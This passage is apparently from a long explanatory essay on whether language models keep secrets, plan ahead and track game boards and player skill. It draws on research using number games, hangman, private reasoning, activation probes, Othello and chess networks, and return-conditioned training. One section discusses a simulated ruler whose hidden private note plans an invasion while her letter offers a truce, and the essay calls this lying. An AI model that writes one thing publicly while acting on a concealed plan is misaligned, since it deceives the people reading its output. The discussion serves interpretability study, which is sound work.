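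Seven of the models had a total of zero because they never said yes. A few came close to one, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 1.085. That looks like luck, because the same model's total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The models said yes most often to seven, which is also people's favourite.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had no number in mind. But their results also fit poorly with the view that a model simulates a weighted set of characters. A model that gave equal weight to ten players, each with a different number, would say yes to each number a tenth of the time. Its probabilities of saying yes would then add up to one, as they would if it had a single number in mind. Any other fixed weights would give the same total. So this test can't distinguish a secret number from a well-maintained set of possibilities, and most of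 the models showed neither. All 17 models had gone through post-training, which may have led them to always give an answer that is right nine times in ten. This is a guess, which running the test on base models would help to check.

Their version of twenty questions is harder to interpret. The model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others in size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 27 of 200 trials, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in none. Huang and colleagues think the models contradict themselves because they have no object in memory. But when they told GPT-4o in every question which object it was thinking of, it still failed 158 of 200 trials, so most of its failures must have some other cause, such as trouble with the comparisons themselves.

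The forum post *there is no one there a simple experiment to convince* describes a cleaner test, which removes the randomness by setting the temperature to zero so that the same text always gets the same reply. A Mistral model replied that it had secretly chosen a number from 1 to 100. The experimenter then replayed the conversation with a different first question. The model's answer implied a number above 50 in one version and a number of 50 or less in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results. One commenter pointed out that commercial systems aren't perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero, but the author had checked Mistral's repeatability.

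The post takes this as evidence that language models aren't conscious, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that choosing the number only when a question forces the choice is a valid way to play, though not how humans do it. The same commenter noted that a model's only source of randomness is token sampling, so forbidding it to write the number down also prevents it from picking one at random.

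The most thorough of these experiments is in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026). The model hosted a game of hangman, so it was supposed to choose a word, then report which of the guessed letters the word contained. After four turns, the experimenters copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether its word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word from the first branch, rejected the other four, and hadn't given the word away earlier.

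They ran this 50 times for each of four open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. With only the public conversation to go on, the models passed between 2 and 12 per cent of the time. When they failed, the larger GPT-OSS model often confirmed several words at once, while the smaller one tended to deny them all. In a second task, the models played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose, and passed 2 to 26 per cent of the time. Failures matter more here than in hangman, because a student could practise on such a patient without noticing that the illness changes.

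Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a better model could not fix this. Suppose that the public conversation fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the user guesses the letter J. The right reply is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz". A model that receives only the public conversation has the same input in both cases, so its reply probabilities are also the same, and they can't be right for both words.

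The argument is sound for a host that might have chosen either word, but it doesn't cover one that always chooses "jazz" after that particular opening. Such a host could work out the word again at every turn, with no memory, and never contradict itself. So a model can have a secret in a plain chat if the secret follows from the text and the weights, but it can't pick one at random and keep it without writing something down.

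### What changes when the model writes in private

The obvious remedy is for the program to write down its object. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that it could do this in a monologue hidden from the user, or in encoded form in the visible conversation. Many current models do generate private reasoning before they reply, and the software hides it from the user. If this reasoning includes the word "kettle", that word is part of the context when the model answers the next question, and nearly all the weight in the formula moves to players who are thinking of a kettle.

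A card-trick puzzle by Huang and colleagues shows how much writing out the steps can help a model. The model had to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then move and remove numbers as instructed until two remained. If it made no mistakes, the two would be equal. DeepSeek-V3 got this right in 4 of 150 trials when it answered directly, and in 48 when it wrote out its steps. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was right every time. But writing did not guarantee a correct answer, and OpenAI's o4-mini was right in only 54 trials.

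The reasoning must also remain in the context. Baldelli and colleagues explain that standard chat systems discard it after each turn because it is long and would soon fill the context. A model may therefore choose "jazz" in private, draw four blanks, and have only the blanks at the next turn. The researchers found inconsistent play of this kind in the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When they kept all the private reasoning, the four open models passed the hangman test 82 to 98 per cent of the time. For some of them, a private note that the model rewrote each turn, usually under 100 tokens long, was enough, with pass rates ranging from 76 to 100 per cent.

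Results improved less evenly when the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The smaller Qwen3 model still passed only 16 per cent of the time with all its reasoning kept. It tended strongly to reveal the diagnosis in this task, so giving a model somewhere to store a secret doesn't ensure that it won't reveal it.

In Conquer Europe, whether Austria has a secret invasion plan depends partly on the software. Suppose that before writing the gracious letter, the model writes a private note: "Accept the truce. March on Milan when the passes clear." If the software keeps this note in the context, Austria is much more likely to attack in April than it would be after the letter alone. In that case, the ruler was lying when she wrote the letter, in as full a sense as a character can lie. The note is also in the context when the model writes the referee's reports, so French spies in Vienna may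 know more about the plan than they plausibly could have learned.

If the software deletes the note once the letter is finished, April's turn starts from the letter and the rest of the public text. The ruler may still attack, since she is described in the opening prompt as wanting the continent. But she then makes that decision in April, and the winter plan matters only through its effect on the letter's wording. In a chat without private reasoning, there may have been no winter plan. The attack and the letter may have only the ruler's ambition in common, even though a reader who sees her army cross the Alps will naturally conclude that the letter was a trick.

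Regenerating April's turn can't fully settle which of these happened. If she attacks in 95 versions out of 100, she may be following a plan, or she may be predictable enough to make the same decision each time without one. Editing the private note to name Bavaria instead of Milan would be more informative. If her army then marches on Bavaria, the note was guiding her, but if it still marches on Milan, the note had no effect on her choice of target.

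Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, suggests that deliberation of this kind, combined with tools, narrows the gap between playing a role and really taking action. An assistant that plans to buy something and then buys it has carried out its intention, and there is little point in adding that it was only pretending. He does not think this gives the assistant needs or desires of its own.

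### Could the plan exist without being written?

A network might be able to store a secret in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, because those from earlier tokens remain available when it predicts later ones. Some commenters on the number game raised this as an objection to the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that a secret must be stored in text. One wrote that a network could, in principle, easily pick a number in an early layer and look it up again later.

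There is good evidence that models can hold one thing in their activations while writing about another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a method for listing the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word on the list was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the list showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

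Planning takes more than holding a thought, and researchers have mostly studied it in rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that a model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme first. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the next line. When the researchers changed these representations, the model changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

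The intervention matters because activations can contain information that the network never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where an observer can decode the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activations from a different couplet changes the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably decode many of its future tokens, even though it has no need to plan. They therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to prepare for the word in the preceding text, which they call backward planning.

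Hanna and Ameisen found their clearest case of planning over a very short span of text. They gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it should have, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Suppressing such features made models less likely to write "an", and strengthening them fixed many of the errors.

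Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models ended the line with it about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. They conclude that these models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. Both studies require forward and backward planning before they count something as a plan, so their disagreement probably comes more from how they measure preparation than from how they define a plan.

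Larger models may do better. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a Claude model had to write the line after "The soldier marched into the night". It wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already on the list of words at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the ending became "morning light". The model changed "coming" to "morning" before reaching the rhyme, which is backward planning, though over only two words.

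The objection is right that a plan can exist without anyone having written it, but this doesn't show that the simulated player had already chosen the kettle. Regenerating the last answer in twenty questions doesn't change the activations for the earlier text, apart from rounding errors. If those activations had stored a single object that determined the answer, regenerating it could not have produced a toaster. They may instead hold several candidates at once, like "rabbit" and "habit", with sampling picking one.

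An invasion is also a much longer plan than a rhyme, and the rhyme experiments cover only a single line of verse. To show that the ruler of Austria was planning an invasion when she wrote her letter, a researcher would have to find a representation of the April attack in the activations for that letter, alter it, and see both the letter and the spring campaign change. Still, Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest a reason why pretraining may produce so little of it. If a network fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", it still continues from the "an" in the training document. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistake, so planning may help it more.

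## Does the model track the board and the player's skill internally?

A correct block at square 9 doesn't show how the network chose it, and Janus's defenders answered Habryka by limiting their claim to the text. That leaves open whether "simulation" also describes anything inside the network, such as a record of the board. Researchers have investigated this question for a few board games.

### Reading the activations and changing them

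Let x stand for the list of activations that one layer of a network produces at a given token. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from x. For noughts and crosses, the researcher would record the activations during thousands of games, label each record with the true content of square 5 (X, O or empty), and fit a table of weights W so that

softmax(Wx)

gives a high probability to the right label. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one.) The researcher then tries the probe on new games. The network itself doesn't change.

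An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the fact. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene, as in the rhyme experiments, by changing the activations to see whether the behaviour follows. The simplest intervention adds a vector:

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "square 5 is empty", and α sets the strength of the change. If the network relies on this record, it should begin to offer square 5 as a move, although the transcript still shows X there. If the record is idle, the moves should stay as they were. Damage to the network could also change its moves, so the convincing result is a switch to the particular moves that suit the altered board.

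### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colour of the disc on a square therefore depends on later captures as well as on who first played there.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memory of whole games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that open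 with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

Their linear probes did badly, getting at best 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, against 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that this more powerful probe may itself be working out the board from a list of moves in the activations. But the same kind of probe got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so training had at least put the information into a more usable form.

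The interventions are better evidence. In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 positions, no legal game could reach the altered boards, so the training games could not have included them. The adjustment still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

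### Whose discs are they?

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories, black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used "mine" and "yours" instead, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe on Othello-GPT from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Adding a single vector at each layer was now enough to change the colour of a disc on the model's internal board, and doing so cut the average number of errors on the altered board from 2.72 to 0.10.

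The network therefore represents the board from the perspective of whichever player is about to move, so "mine" and "yours" swap after each move, as one would expect of a network that supplies the moves for both players. This fits the simulator view, but Othello has the same rules for both colours, so the encoding may simply save the network from learning them twice.

The results also bear on Habryka's objection that a simulator should predict a system by developing it forward in time. Nanda and colleagues could read from Othello-GPT's activations which discs the latest move had flipped. But they point out that the network can't compute the current board by applying such flips one after another, because it would need about 60 layers for a 60-move game and has only eight. Othello-GPT therefore represents the state of the game without replaying it move by move.

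Later work has mostly confirmed the player-relative board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of each probe's accuracy could be matched without the network. His baseline uses who placed each disc but ignores captures, and it correctly classifies 80 per cent of squares as black, white or empty. The old linear probe for those categories scored 74 per cent in his analysis, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks captures. For mine and yours, the baseline scores 81 per cent and the probe 99 per cent, so the activations do contain most of the capture-dependent part of the board in a simple form.

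### Chess games and the people who played them

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Unlike games of random moves, these have stronger and weaker players. The networks read the games one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 …") and learned only to predict the next character. About 99.8 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

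Linear probes on the 16-layer network identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, against 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information about the board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece from its activations, without changing the text of the game. The subtraction raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. The first figure was low largely because the unedited network kept moving the missing piece. The edit also made nearby pawns less distinct in the network's representation of the board.

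Karvonen also used probes to test whether the network represents the players' skill. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which most players in this dataset fall between 1550 and 1900. He trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using positions from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, but a probe on an untrained network was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so part of the answer is easy to get from the moves. He then calculated a skill vector by subtracting the network's average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players. He could add this vector to the network's activations, or subtract it from them, while the network played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300.

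| Network and starting position | Win rate, no change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in the last column are less impressive than the improvements, because damaging a network is much more likely to make it play chess worse than better, though Karvonen did check that at least 98 per cent of the moves stayed legal.

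If the model behaves like a weighted set of players, bad moves in the transcript should make later bad moves more likely. The games with random openings seem to show a version of this effect. Twenty random moves cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the network continued these games as weak players would, and his skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of them as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the loss. The other half may have a different cause, such as the unfamiliarity of the positions, or the vector may be too crude to recover it.

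### One board or many small rules?

Nanda and colleagues suspect that Othello-GPT uses several methods at once to find legal moves. The interventions might suggest that these networks first work out the board and then apply the rules to it, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes Othello-GPT in roughly this way. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are then empty and most of them are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board record still changed the late moves as expected, so the network seems to keep using the board as well.

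The network also fills in its board untidily. One neuron in Othello-GPT responds when someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only to those squares, whereas a programmer would write one capture rule for the whole board. It is often right, since a disc at A4 may well have captured its neighbours, and later layers usually correct the record when it is wrong. Other neurons recognise arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

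These local rules don't contradict the interventions, though they are sometimes taken as showing that there is no world model. The rules describe how the network computes its representation of the board, and the interventions show that it then uses that representation to choose moves. The representation can be accurate and useful even if thousands of narrow rules produced it. But the rules are evidence against the network having found a short general procedure that would work equally well in any position. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly treats Othello-GPT's world model as real but only a partial explanation of its behaviour, alongside brittle heuristics.

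Unfamiliar games expose some of this brittleness. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on about 112,000 human games from online collections of championship play, and its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both networks by replacing their usual moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on human games failed immediately. Even the network trained on random games is less reliable than its headline figure suggests. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. A program that always takes the top prediction would rarely play those moves, but one that samples from the predictions sometimes would.

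The most direct challenge to the idea that these models track the board comes from chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on random, human and computer games, then tested them against an opponent that always moved legally but chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves against it. One trained on ten million random games did so in 97.2 per cent of its games, compared with 17.2 per cent when the opponent played the legal moves that the network itself rated most likely. The test is strict, since one illegal move in a game counts as failure, but a network that had learned the rules of chess would pass it.

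Balogh and Jelasity also report that in most of their networks the board read by the probes had no causal role in predicting the next token. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's result, but their probes read the network's last layer, and the board may affect the prediction at earlier layers. Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his eight-layer network. The edits succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time at the fifth layer but only 42.5 per cent at the last, hardly more than the 41.0 per cent of moves that were legal on the altered board without any edit. By the last layer, the network had presumably finished using the board. The difference in layers may not fully explain the conflict, but it makes the finding about causes much less damaging than the illegal moves.

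### From Othello-GPT to a chat about noughts and crosses

The experiments establish that learning to predict moves can lead a small network to represent a board it has never seen, and to use that representation to choose moves. "Simulation" can therefore describe, at least in part, something inside a network. But these networks learned only to predict moves. Noughts and crosses is a tiny share of a general chat model's training text, so a dedicated representation of the board would reduce the log loss very little.

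The closest evidence about chat models again comes from chess. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, trained 737 linear probes on two ordinary chat models without altering the models. Each probe predicted something such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3, which guessing would get right about half the time. The typical probe was about 97 per cent accurate on Qwen2.5-32B and 89 per cent on Mistral Small 3.1.

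Garg's question applies here too. A chess transcript contains "Nf3" when a knight moves to f3, so some of the accuracy may come from detecting those characters. A sample answer in Modenbach gives a reason for caution. The model lists the pieces and puts White's king on d1, though the king had never left e1. It also lists white bishops on both b2 and e5, though the bishop on e5 had just come from b2. That is the kind of mistake one would expect from scanning a list of moves for squares. This is only one answer, however, and a model's activations could represent the board more accurately than its written answer does.

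Probing a chat model's record of a noughts-and-crosses board would show even less. Marks never move or change sides, so the list of moves gives the whole board, and a baseline like Garg's would score close to 100 per cent. If the software prints the board every turn, the model doesn't need to track it. Memorisation is also more plausible than in Othello, because nine squares allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of X, O and blank, few enough for a large network to learn a reply to each.

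A researcher could still learn something by intervening. When X holds squares 1 and 5 and O holds 2, X threatens to win at 9. The researcher could alter the network's activations to make square 1 seem empty, which would remove the threat. A network that uses an internal board to choose O's move should then give the block a lower probability, even though the transcript still shows X at 1. If O blocked just as often, the edit might have missed the board record that the network uses, or the network might have recognised the text of the position without computing the threat.

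### A board, a rating and a wish to win

Passing that test would show only that a chat model's network has a record of the board, not that anything in the network has the goal of making O win. Othello-GPT, for example, tracks the board accurately after training on 20 million games in which nobody was trying to win.

An estimate of a player's skill is closer to a goal than a representation of the board is, but it is still not a goal. Karvonen's networks played better when he raised this estimate, so they had been capable of better moves than they were making. That would be odd if the networks aimed to win every game, but it is natural if they predict what these particular players would do. A network may still represent the players' goals. To continue a strong player's game well, it has to favour moves that lead to winning positions, and it could do so by estimating what the player wants or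 by learning which moves strong players make.

To find a representation of the goal, a researcher would have to vary the goal while holding skill fixed. In noughts and crosses, a small child fails to block because she hasn't noticed the threat, while a careful player who wants her little brother to win notices it and deliberately plays elsewhere. Both may lose, but the careful player would do so far more reliably. If adding a vector made the model's O play to lose as skilfully as it had played to win, that would be good evidence that the model represents the goal. Subtracting Karvonen's skill vector produces play more like the child's. Representing the goal separately would also have done little to help his networks predict moves, because almost everyone in their training games was presumably trying to win.

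## Why might a more capable model simulate more capable players?

Karvonen's chess networks learned better chess than they usually played, although they were trained only to predict human games. If that holds generally, the best players that language models can simulate should improve as the models get better at prediction.

### From prediction to skill

The argument has four steps.

1. The training text includes skilled play, such as the published games of chess masters.
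2. To predict that play well, a network has to find the moves that skilled players find.
3. Finding them lowers the log loss, so training favours networks that can do it.
4. A context that describes or displays a skilled player can then call on this ability.

Suppose a master's next move is a quiet bishop retreat, and the network gives it a probability of 0.2. The penalty is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A network that gives the retreat a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of only 0.11 nats. Over 40 such moves, the totals are about 64 and 4 nats.

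Few real games allow such a large reduction in loss. When masters choose two good moves equally often, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, and being better at chess can't reduce the resulting loss of 0.69 per move.

The second step is more open to doubt, because a network can predict many moves for shallow reasons. Players usually recapture after losing a piece, and most open with a few popular moves. But these habits predict only some moves, and memorized games soon stop helping too, since the games of Karvonen's larger network quickly departed from those in its training data. After that, the network needs some calculation that tends to produce the master's move, though it need not resemble the master's thinking. Karvonen's results also suggest that a larger network learns more skill from the same text, since his 16-layer network beat Stockfish more often than his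 8-layer one.

### Why weak players stay weak

Better prediction can make some simulated players stronger and others weaker. The careful player and the small child in the noughts-and-crosses example blocked with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.25. Suppose they appear equally often in the training text, and a poor model can't tell from the context which of them is playing. Its best prediction is then 0.575 for both. A better model that can tell them apart predicts 0.90 for the careful player, whose simulated play gets stronger, and 0.25 for the child, whose simulated play gets weaker. Counting only whether O blocks, the average penalty falls from 0.58 to 0.33 for the careful player and from 0.78 to 0.56 for the child.

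Predicting mistakes takes some skill. A crude model might depict a chess beginner by playing random moves, or by moving a piece that was captured ten moves ago. Real beginners make more specific mistakes, such as taking a pawn and overlooking the bishop that guards it. To predict that, a network has to represent both the threat and the likelihood that this player will miss it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, compares such a predictor to an actress who plays someone she knows well. She can correctly guess and perform that person's errors without being equally prone to error herself.

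Under Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a better model can simulate a wider range of players. Which player it simulates still depends on the context. Given the start of an anonymous online game, a stronger base model should simulate an ordinary player more convincingly. After post-training, the model may simulate a competent player by default, because a helpful assistant is usually supposed to be competent.

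### Does skill stop at the best author?

So far, the argument covers only players as capable as the best in the training text. Yudkowsky argues that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the smartest person who contributed to it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. His examples include cryptographic hashes, which Habryka also used, and a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a network that has read "8,633" has to factorise it to predict what follows.

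Much ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper, for example, reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. The writer may also have had more time to think. A correspondence chess player may study a position for three days, but the network must predict the first token of the move using a fixed number of layers.

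The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. The disease is new and they don't understand it, but they can still record the symptoms. A network that reliably predicts the fever from the earlier notes would need something like a theory of the disease.

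Several readers disputed Yudkowsky's wording in the comments. One objected that he had shown only that the training *task* is prediction, while his title is a claim about what the trained networks *are*. Others argued over his statement that the task is harder than being a human. People also face tasks that no human does perfectly, so the comparison may prove little. A defender replied that the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability, but granted that this is little help in predicting how far a particular network will get.

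The weaker claim seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea that the objective itself limits a model to human ability. But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't learn to factorise products of large primes, so it will keep being penalised on those lists.

The model can also predict things that its characters cannot. Suppose a network has learned how the new disease develops. If a user gives it case notes that stop at the cough, it should continue them with the fever. But if the user writes a scene in which the bat farmer asks a doctor what will happen next, the best prediction is whatever a doctor would have told him that day, perhaps that he had a cold. What the network has learned about the disease would affect the narration but not the doctor's answer. Similarly, in Conquer Europe, the referee's account of a battle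 might reflect a better understanding of war than any general in the game displays.

Janus also argues that what a network can learn is limited by the general structure that all the performances in its training data reveal together, not by the best of those performances, although Janus adds that this knowledge may be hard to extract. For example, thousands of games between poor chess players show how the pieces move and which positions tend to lead to a win. Janus's main example is the Decision Transformer, a system that, according to Janus, was trained on random behaviour and performed as well as the best methods of its kind.

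### Asking for a high score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on records of behaviour in games and control tasks. Each record has the form

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where sₜ is the state at step t, such as the current screen of a video game, and aₜ is the action taken. R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, which is the sum of all the rewards from step t to the end:

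R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

The researchers can fill in these returns because the records are complete. The network learns to predict each action from the state and the return that actually followed.

The return of a new game isn't known yet, so the user enters a desired one, and the network predicts the action that would have come before such a return. After each step, the software subtracts the reward just received from the desired return, and the network uses the remainder to predict the next action. A chess record with a White win in its heading could similarly make a language model more likely to produce moves that lead to a White victory.

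The example that best fits Janus's description is a small puzzle about finding the shortest path to a goal in a network of connected points. The reward is −1 for every step before reaching the goal and 0 once there. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks. Most of these wander, but from any given point a few happen to take a direct route to the goal. When the researchers asked for the highest possible return at each point, the model produced optimal paths, although none of the walks in its training data were attempts to reach the goal.

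The larger experiments used better data. For the Atari video games, Chen and colleagues used half a million steps of play recorded while another AI system was learning. For simulated walking and running tasks, they used records from partly or fully trained controllers. The comparison with plain imitation, which used the same records without the returns, suggests where the benefit came from. The scores below are scaled so that an expert controller gets 100.

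| Task and source of the records | Asking for a high return | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one mediocre controller | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| Hopper, one mediocre controller | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| HalfCheetah, a controller's whole training history | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| Hopper, a controller's whole training history | 82.7 | 27.6 |

Asking for a high return helped a great deal when the records mixed clumsy early attempts with later, better ones, but did little when they all showed similar skill. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best-scoring part of the data, and on most tasks the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best version of this method. In these tasks it seems mainly to have picked out the good behaviour already in the records, which is useful but less than Janus's example suggests.

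*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two further weaknesses of the method. One is that asking for a high return can produce reckless choices when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 once in 20 tries and otherwise nothing. The gamble returns only 0.5 on average. But every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a system asked for 10 will gamble every time, and more data won't help. A language model asked to continue a chess game that White wins in four moves may make a similar error. Games that short usually end because Black misses a simple threat, so the model would have White make such a threat even if the actual opponent is sure to see it.

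The method also can't combine the good parts of different records. One player might reach a strong position from a new opening and then lose, while another reaches the same position from a different opening and wins. Standard reinforcement learning can pass the value of that position back to the new opening. In a Decision Transformer's training data, the new opening is only ever followed by a loss, so asking for a win doesn't lead the model to play it. The survey reports a 2022 proof that conditioning on returns finds the best behaviour only under strict conditions, including that actions have nearly predictable consequences and that the data covers expert play.

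### A vote among weak players

The clearest case of simulated characters surpassing the people in the training data comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several networks on Lichess games, excluding players above a certain rating. They tested whether the networks could play better than the strongest player in the training data, which they call transcendence.

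Ordinary sampling shouldn't let a model outperform the best player in its training data. If a randomly chosen player supplies the move for each position in the data, the network that minimises the log loss predicts the average of the players' probabilities. Sampling from that average gives an expected result equal to the average of the players' expected results, which can't exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for single decisions in their simplified setting. They also prove that a lower temperature can change the outcome, because it favours the most common move, as a majority vote would.

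Suppose that every player chooses the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of three errors 20 per cent of the time. A program that always picks the most likely move will then play the best move every time, although no player in the data does. A player would get five such decisions in a row right only about once in a hundred attempts.

The vote works because the players make different mistakes. If they all made the same tempting mistake, it would have a probability of 0.6 and would win the vote.

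| Temperature | Chance of the best move: errors spread over three moves | Chance of the best move: everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

In the experiment, the networks had about 50 million parameters and were trained on the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them at any temperature.

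The improvement came mainly from a small share of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions. This fits a pattern in which weak players do reasonably well for most of the game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of those blunders.

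Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In common positions, players in the dataset with the higher cut-off chose less varied moves. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players presumably share more of their remaining misunderstandings, as in the right-hand column of the table. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from just three datasets, and other things about the players changed as variety steadily fell.

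Low-temperature sampling produces a player that matches nobody in the training data. It has the group's knowledge without most of the individual slips, and producing it changes only the sampling, not the network. But it is not a very strong player. Most of the players in Karvonen's Lichess data were rated above 1550. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions that no human expert could devise.

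### What limits a simulated player?

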